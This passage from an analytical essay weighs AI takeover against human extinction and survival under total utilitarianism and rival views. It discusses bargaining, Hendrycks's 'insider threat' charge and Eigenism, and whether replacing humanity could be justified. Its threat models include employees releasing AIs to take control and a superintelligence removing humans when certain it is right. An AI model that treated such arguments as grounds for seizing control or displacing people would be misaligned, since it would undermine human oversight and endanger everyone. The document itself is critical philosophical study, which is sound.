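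For the third row, suppose that a common-sense utopia around one star gets halfway to the maximum of 1 for good things, and that an equal amount of bad things gets halfway to an equally large maximum for bad ones. If a civilization fills 10²² stars and devotes one part in 10²² of its resources to suffering, that is one star's worth. It subtracts 0.5, so the future can't be worth more than 0.5 however happy everyone else is.

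Only the view in the fourth row is easy to satisfy, and it has a strange implication. If a million galaxies of misery were exactly offset by happiness elsewhere, the total would be zero, as it would be after extinction. On this view, adding one happy solar system would make this a mostly great future.

These views can rank the catastrophes in opposite orders. Someone who holds the fourth view might score a future in which ten billion people live well around one star at 0.8. Disempowered survival would then be a fairly small loss and extinction an enormous one, whereas on totalism the two are nearly tied.

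One example in the essays concerns a person who is unsure which view is right and gives equal credence to a linear view and two views on which value levels off. Common-sense utopia scores 0.0001 on the linear view and 0.8 on each of the others, for an average of about 0.53. Judged by that average, the person should prefer a guaranteed common-sense utopia to a coin flip between extinction and the best future. But averaging assumes that all three views have the same amount at stake, which MacAskill and Moorhouse call arbitrary. The methods they find more plausible give the linear view more weight when the options are all better than extinction.

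### A utopia near the bottom of the scale

Suppose the hundred billion people in common-sense utopia are biological and never leave the solar system. By Bostrom's figures, the supercluster could support 10²³ such people, so this future scores 10¹¹ / 10²³ = 10⁻¹². Disempowered survival with ten billion people scores 10⁻¹³. The difference between a free, contented humanity and one that has lost control of everything beyond its own star is therefore less than a trillionth of the value at stake. A totalist using the two-factor model would have to classify either future, if permanent, as one in which humanity did not survive.

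Freedom matters much more if people can still change their minds and expand into space. A 1% chance that they would later fill the supercluster with people living equally good lives is worth 0.01, ten billion times as much as the utopia itself. Disempowered people have no such chance unless they can regain control.

MacAskill's estimate for surviving futures is much higher than 10⁻¹² because some of them would use the stars fairly well. Still, a future worth 0.1 is nine times closer to empty extinction at 0 than to the best future at 1. If an AI takeover were worth 0.02, losing control would reduce the future's value by 0.08, while a future under human control would already fall 0.9 short of the best. A loss of 0.08 would still be large in absolute terms. With room for 10³⁸ digital minds, it is equivalent to 8 × 10³⁶ happy ones at any time.

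These numbers also imply that a gamble with a 20% chance of the best future and an 80% chance of extinction is twice as good as an average future without extinction. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that someone could accept this and still think it wrong to take the gamble.

### Bargains between value systems

People can hit a narrow target if they aim at it. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that very few ways of shaping metal produce a working aircraft, yet aircraft are common because engineers wanted to build them. If nearly everyone who thought hard enough about ethics would come to want the best future, even a dictator might produce it. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that a surprising number of readers of early drafts believed this.

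The essays argue against relying on people to converge on the right moral views and act on them. If there are objective moral truths, they may seem so alien that people who learn them don't want to act on them. If there aren't, people who start with different intuitions have little reason to reach the same views. Even two hedonistic utilitarians could disagree about which experiences are best.

Greater wealth might not help much either. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that billionaires give away around $50 billion a year, about 6% of what their wealth would earn at a 5% return. This is weak evidence against Greenblatt's hope that very rich people will devote much of their wealth to doing good, though people who own galaxies might behave differently.

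Bargaining is a more promising route because it can work even if only a minority wants the best future. A majority content with the Milky Way could leave the other galaxies to the totalists, as in Greenblatt's example of altruists buying computation from people who wanted land on Earth. Two groups can also share the same resources. For example, hedonists and people who care mainly about wisdom might agree to create minds that are both blissful and wise.

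This gives a totalist a reason to prefer shared power to one-person rule. In a hypothetical case, a hundred people own equal shares of the stars. One is a totalist, nine want to build as many monuments as possible, and ninety want a good life near home. Only the totalist's stars produce much welfare.

| Who decides | What happens | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| All hundred, without trade | The totalist uses 1% of the stars | 0.01 |
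| All hundred, with trade | The ninety swap their distant stars for property near home, and the ten buyers split the stars evenly | About 0.1 |
| One of the hundred, chosen at random | There is a 1% chance that the totalist rules | 0.01 |

A sole ruler who wants only a good life near home may have no use for distant stars, but the totalist has nothing to trade for them. The same is true when the ruler is an AI. Several AI systems with different goals might bargain with one another, but they would have little reason to bargain with humans who owned nothing they wanted.

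The tenfold gain depends on most people being easy to satisfy. If the other ninety-nine all wanted as many monuments as possible, trade would leave the totalist with about 1%. The example matches a rough guess by MacAskill and Moorhouse that altruists are ten times as common among people whose wants grow with resources as in the whole population. They add that great wealth and advice from superintelligent AI could give many more people wants that grow with resources, including selfish wants.

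Bargaining also allows extortion through threats to create suffering, which worried Sotala and Gloor. If people used 1% of all resources to carry out threats, and the suffering was as intense as the happiness elsewhere, the score would fall by only 0.02. If a unit of resources could produce a hundred times as much suffering as happiness, the total would be negative. A world with a sole ruler mostly avoids this danger. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it may be hard to design a legal system that reliably prevents such threats, so shared power is better for a totalist only if the gains from trade outweigh the harm from threats.

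### The 2025 debate week

Five months before the series appeared, the Effective Altruism Forum held a week-long debate on a similar choice. Tremlett (2025), in *Announcing*, asked users how strongly they agreed that additional work would do more good by reducing the chance of our extinction than by increasing the value of futures where we survive. Users placed their avatars on a line from "strong disagree" to "strong agree" and could add a comment.

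The vote is poor evidence even of what effective altruists believe. Users chose whether to take part, and they placed their avatars on a public banner where others might influence them. They also interpreted the question differently. A footnote in *Discussion Thread* defined "our extinction" as the end of all intelligent life from Earth, so it would not count as extinction if an AI killed every human and lived on. One voter thought this definition completely changed the question's meaning and chose to ignore it. The organizers then considered counting a takeover as extinction only if the AI had no moral value. Another commenter objected that this built a moral judgment into the question, and asked what would happen if some small part of the AI system had value.

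The written reasons are more informative, because two people could vote the same way and rank the four catastrophes very differently. Several people in *Discussion Thread* thought that improving the future mattered more but preferred to work on preventing extinction, because they saw no reliable way to make surviving futures better. Some expected the future to contain more suffering than happiness, so they thought preventing extinction would do harm. One saw no value in creating future people but prioritized improving the lives of those who will exist if we survive, since there could be astronomically many of them. Another expected most AI catastrophes to leave the AI in existence, so they counted work against these catastrophes as improving the future rather than preventing extinction.

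*jackva's quick takes* objected to the debate itself, arguing that few projects clearly do one of these things without the other, and that publicly weighing extinction against other losses could alienate people for little practical benefit.

### Futures worse than nothing, and whether anyone can help

The two-factor model assumes that surviving futures are good on average. Suppose that 70% of them are worth 0.2 and 30% are worth −0.4. The average is 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.02, so perfect safety gains very little. If the bad futures were worth −0.5 instead, the average would be −0.01 and greater safety would make things worse, though improving the surviving futures would still be good.

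*Better Futures* says little about negative futures. Tremlett (2026), in *Better Futures Highlight Week*, invited Forum users to question Moorhouse about the series, and one argued that future people will be so different from us that we should expect the future to be neutral. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse replied that the series left out negative futures to keep its argument focused, not because they are unimportant or very unlikely. MacAskill also concentrates on the upside because people will probably create terrible things less often than they miss chances to create good ones, and because many researchers who study astronomical suffering have found it hard to know what would reduce it. He isn't certain of this. He would give suffering perhaps four to ten times as much weight as happiness to allow for doubt about which moral view is right, whereas a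 strict totalist would weight them equally.

Even if the average future is good, the futures that safety work rescues may be worse than average. MacAskill and Trammell imagine a world that is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and a future worth 0.19, or badly run, with a 38% risk and a future worth 0.01. The average surviving future seems to be worth 0.1. But if we learn that our work stopped a catastrophe, the chance that the world is badly run rises to 95%, and its expected future is worth only 0.019. Preventing the catastrophe is therefore about a fifth as valuable as it first appeared.

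Critics more often doubt that anyone can deliberately improve the distant future. *Existential Choices Debate Week* (2025), the Forum's list of posts, includes one by David Manheim whose title raises this question. The effects of most actions fade, but extinction is permanent. MacAskill replies that some effects may soon last just as long, because AI could enforce institutions indefinitely and the first settlers of space may keep what they claim. The same reply supports work against AI takeover. An AI civilization may outlast us whatever we do, so preventing a takeover is worthwhile only if we can predict that human control would be better. That prediction is also a judgment about the quality of the future rather than its existence.

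MacAskill still calls tractability the strongest argument against the series. The supplement's guess is that improving surviving futures is 10 to 100 times less tractable than preventing catastrophe but also 10 to 100 times more neglected, which roughly cancels out, and that the scale of the problem is about 100 times that of not surviving. Taken literally, these guesses would make work on better futures about 100 times as valuable as preventing catastrophe, but MacAskill and Trammell claim only that it is at least in the same range of priority. Their caution seems reasonable, since the tractability figure is a guess about a field that barely exists. They point out that work on AI safety also looked hopeless at first.

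One of their proposals is to choose an AI's values so that it would create a good future even if it escaped human control. If this worked, a takeover that killed everyone could count as survival in the two-factor model.

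## 2025 to 2026: whether the ranking would justify replacing humanity

Some critics think that a theory that can count everyone's death as part of a good outcome must be false. Their objection goes roughly like this:

1. A civilization of happy AIs could contain more welfare than any civilization that humans would run.
2. If so, totalism ranks a future in which those AIs replace us above one in which we survive.
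3. Anyone who wants the best outcome should therefore welcome the replacement, and should accept a serious risk of human extinction for a chance at it.

The size of the possible future population makes the objection stronger. The supercluster has room for 10⁴⁵ digital lives, so the AI civilization would have to score only about 10⁻³⁵ higher than the human one on the 0-to-1 scale to make up for killing all eight billion people alive today.

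Total utilitarianism can favor replacing humanity even when the replacement is unlikely to go well. In the earlier example about handing over control, doing so immediately was worth more than keeping control forever, even though the AIs had a 70% chance of creating nothing of value. Handing over control still ranks higher if the AIs are certain to kill everyone.

Others besides strict totalists have this problem. In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (2025), the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong criticize three recent books on the moral standing of animals and AI systems, by Jonathan Birch, Jeff Sebo and Webb Keane. They argue that all three writers endorse general principles that could lead us to give human interests a radically lower priority, but recommend fairly conservative policies.

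### The utility monster

The objection long predates modern AI. Nozick's utility monster, which gets far more welfare from resources than anyone else, dates from the 1974 book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. Utilitarianism normally favors sharing, since a meal does more good for a hungry person than for a full one, but the monster's gains don't shrink as it gets more.

Suppose a hundred people have a hundred meals, and each person gets 10 units of welfare from a first meal. The monster gets 1,000 units from every meal, however many it has already eaten. Total welfare is 1,000 if each person eats one meal and 100,000 if the monster eats them all. Giving a meal to a person instead of the monster lowers the total by 990 units, so utilitarianism seems to require the people to starve.

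In a modern version, Hendrycks (2026) asks in *Eigenism* whether the mayor of Chicago should sell the city's parks to buy a supercomputer for an AI whose euphoria is thousands of times more intense than any human's. A utilitarian mayor would have to sell them if the AI's bliss outweighed what people would lose.

People can choose whether to build such an AI, whereas Nozick's utility monster already exists. On many moral views, they can easily avoid the problem by not building it. Totalists can't avoid it so easily, because on their view failing to create a happy being loses as much welfare as taking the same welfare away from an existing one. Shulman and Bostrom's super-beneficiaries are therefore a problem for totalists even before anybody builds one.

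Total utilitarianism can favor the AIs even if their lives are barely worth living, which is a version of Parfit's repugnant conclusion. Hendrycks also compares a billion humans who have joyful lives with a hundred trillion AIs who only just prefer being switched on to being switched off. There are 100,000 times as many AIs, so if each human life is worth 100 units of welfare, the AIs' total is larger as long as each AI's life is worth more than 0.001 units.

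### Utilitarians inside AI companies

In September 2026, AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) turned this puzzle about total utilitarianism into an accusation against people who hold the theory. *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, a forum post that shared the essay with effective altruists, attributes it to Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety. Hendrycks argues that many people who shape AI at the leading companies are utilitarians or lean that way, and that the US public should regard their influence as an "insider threat".

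The argument doesn't require any of them to want humans dead, and Hendrycks grants that perhaps none do. He also grants that many would rather reserve some resources for humanity, as Shulman and Bostrom suggested. But nobody can control the future precisely enough to guarantee that. If the public voted to limit the power of AIs and keep humans in charge, a utilitarian employee might see this as locking in human values and as an enormous loss for future AIs. The employee might then release AIs that share utilitarian values and can take control, accepting some risk that humanity would die out.

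This is a coherent way for the ranking to cause a disaster. How many people would act like this is another matter. Hendrycks offers three main kinds of evidence:

- **Estimates.** Andrew Critch, a researcher at UC Berkeley, puts the share of AI professionals who are comfortable with human extinction because AI will be morally superior at about 10%. Critch thinks another view, that humans should go extinct because AI will be fitter for survival, has about 5% support.
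- **Personal ties.** Several senior people at the AI company Anthropic have shared a home with, or married, founders of the effective altruism movement. Hendrycks adds that effective altruists hold leading positions in alignment at OpenAI and DeepMind.
- **Published arguments.** Hendrycks cites Davidson's comparison of human and AI takeover, and the case that Matthew Adelstein, who has worked at Forethought, made for handing control to AIs that reflect on ethics.

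In 2024 Critch guessed from conversations with hundreds of colleagues that more than 1% of AI developers, and maybe as many as 10%, were okay with causing human extinction for the sake of some other goal. Hendrycks's figures for the two views he lists add up to about 15% if few people hold both, which is above Critch's range. People who think AI will be morally superior may mean that it will be wiser or kinder than us, which isn't a belief about total welfare.

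The personal ties are even weaker evidence. They show that some people at Anthropic know effective altruists very well, but not what those people at Anthropic believe. Kokotajlo had also pointed out in 2024 that few effective altruists are strict hedonistic utilitarians. A commenter on *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's* found the accusation odd because the movement seems almost obsessed with preventing human extinction. The published arguments do exist, but Davidson compared AI rule with rule by one person, as Hendrycks acknowledges, not with democracy.

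Hendrycks also sees a warning sign in the way researchers at Bostrom's now-closed Future of Humanity Institute sometimes distinguished "x-risk", the risk to all intelligent life from Earth, from "hx-risk", the risk to humans. A future in which humans vanish and blissful AIs inherit the universe would count towards hx-risk but hardly towards x-risk. Someone could use these terms to play down human deaths, but a person who thinks human extinction is the worse of the two would also need separate words for them.

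As a remedy, AI Frontiers suggests that once AI can do most AI research by itself, the government could step in to block the influence of utilitarian employees. This would reduce the danger Hendrycks describes, but it could also increase the danger of human tyranny, because employees who can refuse to cooperate make it harder for a government to seize power with AI.

### Would totalists want a takeover?

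Another commenter on *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's* thought that even someone who wants flourishing AIs to inherit the universe has no reason to build superintelligence carelessly. The commenter argued that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue arbitrary goals rather than anyone's welfare, so a totalist would still have to solve alignment first. A third commenter doubted this, because an AI that aimed to maximize its own wellbeing could succeed and still wipe out humanity.

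Such an AI is possible, but a totalist shouldn't count on getting one by accident. A single happy mind of ordinary size would also add almost nothing to total welfare. So unless Barnett is right that human and AI control are about equally good, totalists have a strong reason to prevent an ordinary takeover.

This reply only partly answers the objection, because it doesn't cover someone who designs AIs to be happy, checks that they are, and then gives them control of the world.

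In the same discussion, one commenter complained that Hendrycks assumes impartiality must be wrong because it leads to a conclusion that people dislike. The commenter argued that slave owners would also have disliked impartial utilitarians telling them to free their slaves.

Totalists use unwelcome conclusions as evidence against other views. Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill argue against neutrality about happy lives on the grounds that it can favor an empty universe over a nearly perfect one. If that counts as evidence against neutrality, our horror at replacement counts as some evidence against totalism, though it doesn't refute totalism by itself. How much it counts depends on whether the horror comes from moral insight or from our being the ones who would die.

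### Eigenism

Hendrycks's alternative, which he calls Eigenism, gives up impartiality. An eigenist values an outcome at

S = c₁w₁ + c₂w₂ + … + cₙwₙ,

where *w* is each individual's welfare and *c* is that individual's connectedness to the eigenist, meaning how much of the eigenist's identity the individual carries in the form of shared history, relationships, values and so on. Totalism gives everyone the same *c*. Egoism sets it at 1 for oneself and 0 for everybody else. In the version that Hendrycks favors, individuals who carry the same information split the credit for it, so a trillion identical minds get no more weight between them than one would.

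A community can also use the formula. Suppose a billion humans have a welfare of 100 each. Suppose also that a tenth of their community's identity is generic, such as a common language, so AIs could carry it too. The rest exists only in the humans.

| What happens | Welfare of each AI | Total welfare | Value to the community |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans live alone | – | 10¹¹ | 100 |
| A hundred trillion AIs join them | 1 | 10¹⁴ | 90 |
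| A hundred trillion AIs replace them | 1 | 10¹⁴ | 0.1 |
| A hundred trillion AIs replace them | 2,000 | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 200 |

In the second row, the AIs take over nearly all the credit for the generic tenth, so the value is (0.9 × 100) + (0.1 × 1), or about 90. Adding more AIs hardly changes that value. Eigenism therefore rules out the repugnant version of replacement, in which a huge number of barely happy AIs outweighs a smaller number of flourishing people.

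The last row is less reassuring, because Eigenism too favors the replacement if the AIs are more than ten times as happy as the humans they replace. With a smaller overlap they would have to be happier still, more than a million times as happy if they carried a millionth of the community's identity. Hendrycks treats a distant utility monster as having no connection to the community, so no amount of happiness would be enough. But an AI that learned from human writing would probably have some connection to it.

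In *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog raises many other problems. One is that eigenism recommends creating trillions of miserable people in a world where everyone is already miserable. If everyone in the example has a welfare of −100 and we add a vast number of people at −50, the newcomers dominate the generic tenth and the value rises from −100 to −95. Eigenism also implies that if a great many copies of someone are already being tortured, torturing 100,000 more is hardly bad.

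Bentham's Bulldog also thinks Eigenism gives the wrong reason for loving one's family. The view implies that a parent should save a stranger's child instead of their own if the stranger's child happened to carry more of the parent's identity. This would rarely happen, since connectedness includes shared history, but most parents would reject the conclusion even then.

The weights are also hard to accept, though Hendrycks's example was supposed to match common sense. Under its rough estimates, a person should give their own welfare about 900 billion times as much weight as a foreign stranger's. The family dog gets about three-quarters as much weight as all 7.8 billion foreign strangers combined. Hendrycks calls these figures illustrative and notes that people also have reasons to uphold rules against harming strangers.

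So Eigenism does not easily avoid the objection. But critics of totalism don't need Eigenism, because rejecting the replacement of humanity doesn't require a formula that ranks every outcome.

### Dying out and being gone

The philosopher Émile Torres, a longtime critic of longtermism, wrote a 2025 article about a superintelligence that kills everyone. Torres separated two things that might be bad about this: *going extinct*, the process of dying out, and *being extinct*, the state of there being no more humans. Torres then sorted views about extinction into three positions.

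| Position | Going extinct | Being extinct | If an AI persuades everyone to stop having children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence views | Bad if it involves suffering or early death | Neither good nor bad | Nothing bad has happened |
| Further-loss views | Bad for the same reasons | Also bad, and perhaps far worse | A great loss |
| Pro-extinctionist views | Bad for the same reasons, on most versions | Better than continuing to exist | A good outcome, for most |

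Torres, who mostly holds an equivalence view, doesn't think this makes a violent extinction any less terrible. Eight billion people would die, and knowing that nobody would come after them could add to their despair. On this view, human extinction is no less bad however happy the AIs are afterward.

Torres classes totalism as a further-loss view, which is right if nobody replaces us. If happy AIs replace us, the further loss is smaller, and if they have more welfare than we would have had, the loss becomes a gain. A totalist can therefore agree with Parfit about a nuclear war that kills everyone and with a pro-extinctionist about some AI takeovers.

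Torres points out that definitions of "humanity" that include machines can hide disagreement about replacing humans. Two people can both say that we must prevent human extinction, even if only one of them objects to AIs replacing every living human.

Vilaça (2026), in *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments*, replied that Torres never explains why these three positions are the main ones and generalizes about whole schools of thought from a few texts. Vilaça also objected to Torres applying the label "digital eugenics" to an article that Vilaça wrote with Andrea Lavazza about creating artificial successors. Vilaça and Lavazza had considered only a case in which human extinction was imminent and irreversible, and asked whether successors that preserved some of what is valuable about us would be better than nothing.

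Vilaça's complaint matters for the ranking because preferring happy AIs to an empty universe is much less radical than preferring them to living humans. Nearly every totalist accepts the first preference, and many people who strongly oppose replacing humanity could accept it too.

### Better, permitted, and permitted without consent

Even people who think the world would be better without us rarely conclude that anyone may kill us. The philosopher David Benatar, for example, thinks it would be better if humans died out, but accepts this only if people choose not to have children. Bentham's Bulldog makes a related point about Hendrycks's use of the repugnant conclusion, which is a claim about which of two worlds is better, not about whether anyone should turn the worse one into the better one.

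The dispute over replacement runs together three claims:

| Claim | What it requires besides totalism |
|---|---|
| A happy AI civilization would be a better outcome than a human one | The AIs really do have more welfare in total |
| Someone may replace humanity in order to bring it about | The right act is always the one with the best expected outcome, and no other available act does better |
| They may do so without other people's consent | Consent and rights matter only through their effects on welfare |

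Totalism, as a theory about which outcomes are better, supports only the first claim, and only if the facts are right. Act utilitarianism combines totalism with the principle that we should always do whatever has the best expected outcome, and so supplies the moral premises for the other two claims. If replacing humanity were the best available option, act utilitarianism would require it, not just permit it, whatever the public had voted for. Since Hendrycks defines utilitarianism as *aiming* to maximize total welfare, the charge is fair against anyone who holds the theory in that form.

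An act utilitarian still has to compare replacement with every other option, including sharing resources with humans. If an AI civilization would score 0.6, leaving humans 0.01% of the resources would lower that score by at most 0.00006. If attacking the humans instead would add more than a one in 10,000 risk of a war that ruins the whole future, sparing them is better.

Utilitarians also have a reason not to act alone. Suppose twenty groups could each release an AI to replace us, and each has only a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that its AI would create a wonderful future. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one group makes this mistake is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A rule against acting without broad agreement would prevent most of these disasters. Rule utilitarians, who judge acts by whether they follow the rules that would produce the most welfare, can therefore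 reject the third claim.

For an act utilitarian, though, these reasons to hold back depend on the circumstances. Neither would apply to a superintelligence that could remove humans without risk and was certain it was right.

A totalist who believes in rights can oppose replacing humanity even if the ranking favors it. Most people agree that it is better for five patients to live than for one, but they don't think a surgeon may kill one patient to give five others the organs they need. Someone can likewise think that a universe of happy AIs would be better than ours and that killing people to create it would be murder. These views are consistent, but holding both means giving up the idea that we should always bring about the best outcome.

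### Being unsure about totalism

Few people in this debate are strict totalists. Being unsure about totalism seems like a good reason not to stake humanity on it, but the strength of that reason depends on how one compares totalism with other moral theories.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that act utilitarianism is true and a 90% chance that replacing humanity would violate everyone's rights. Replacement would raise the future's score from 0.3 to 0.6. If *K* is how wrong replacement is on the rights view, measured on the same scale, its expected value is

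(0.1 × 0.3) − (0.9 × *K*) = 0.03 − 0.9*K*.

Replacement comes out ahead if *K* is below about 0.033. The theories themselves don't tell us what *K* is:

- If the wrong is only as large as the welfare lost in eight billion deaths, *K* is about 10⁻³⁵ and replacement wins easily. It would win even if act utilitarianism had a one-in-a-million chance of being true.
- If we assume that both theories have equally much at stake, *K* is 0.3 and the expected value is −0.24. Replacement would then need act utilitarianism to be more likely than not.
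- If the right not to be killed is absolute, no amount of AI welfare could outweigh it. But then even a tiny chance that the rights view is true would settle the matter.

Another approach is to model the theories as bargaining, as people with different values might, which leads to something like Shulman and Bostrom's split. Hendrycks replies that someone may have to choose between guaranteed human survival and a chance at the stars, and that a utilitarian would then probably choose the stars. But someone who gives totalism only 10% of the vote could well choose survival.
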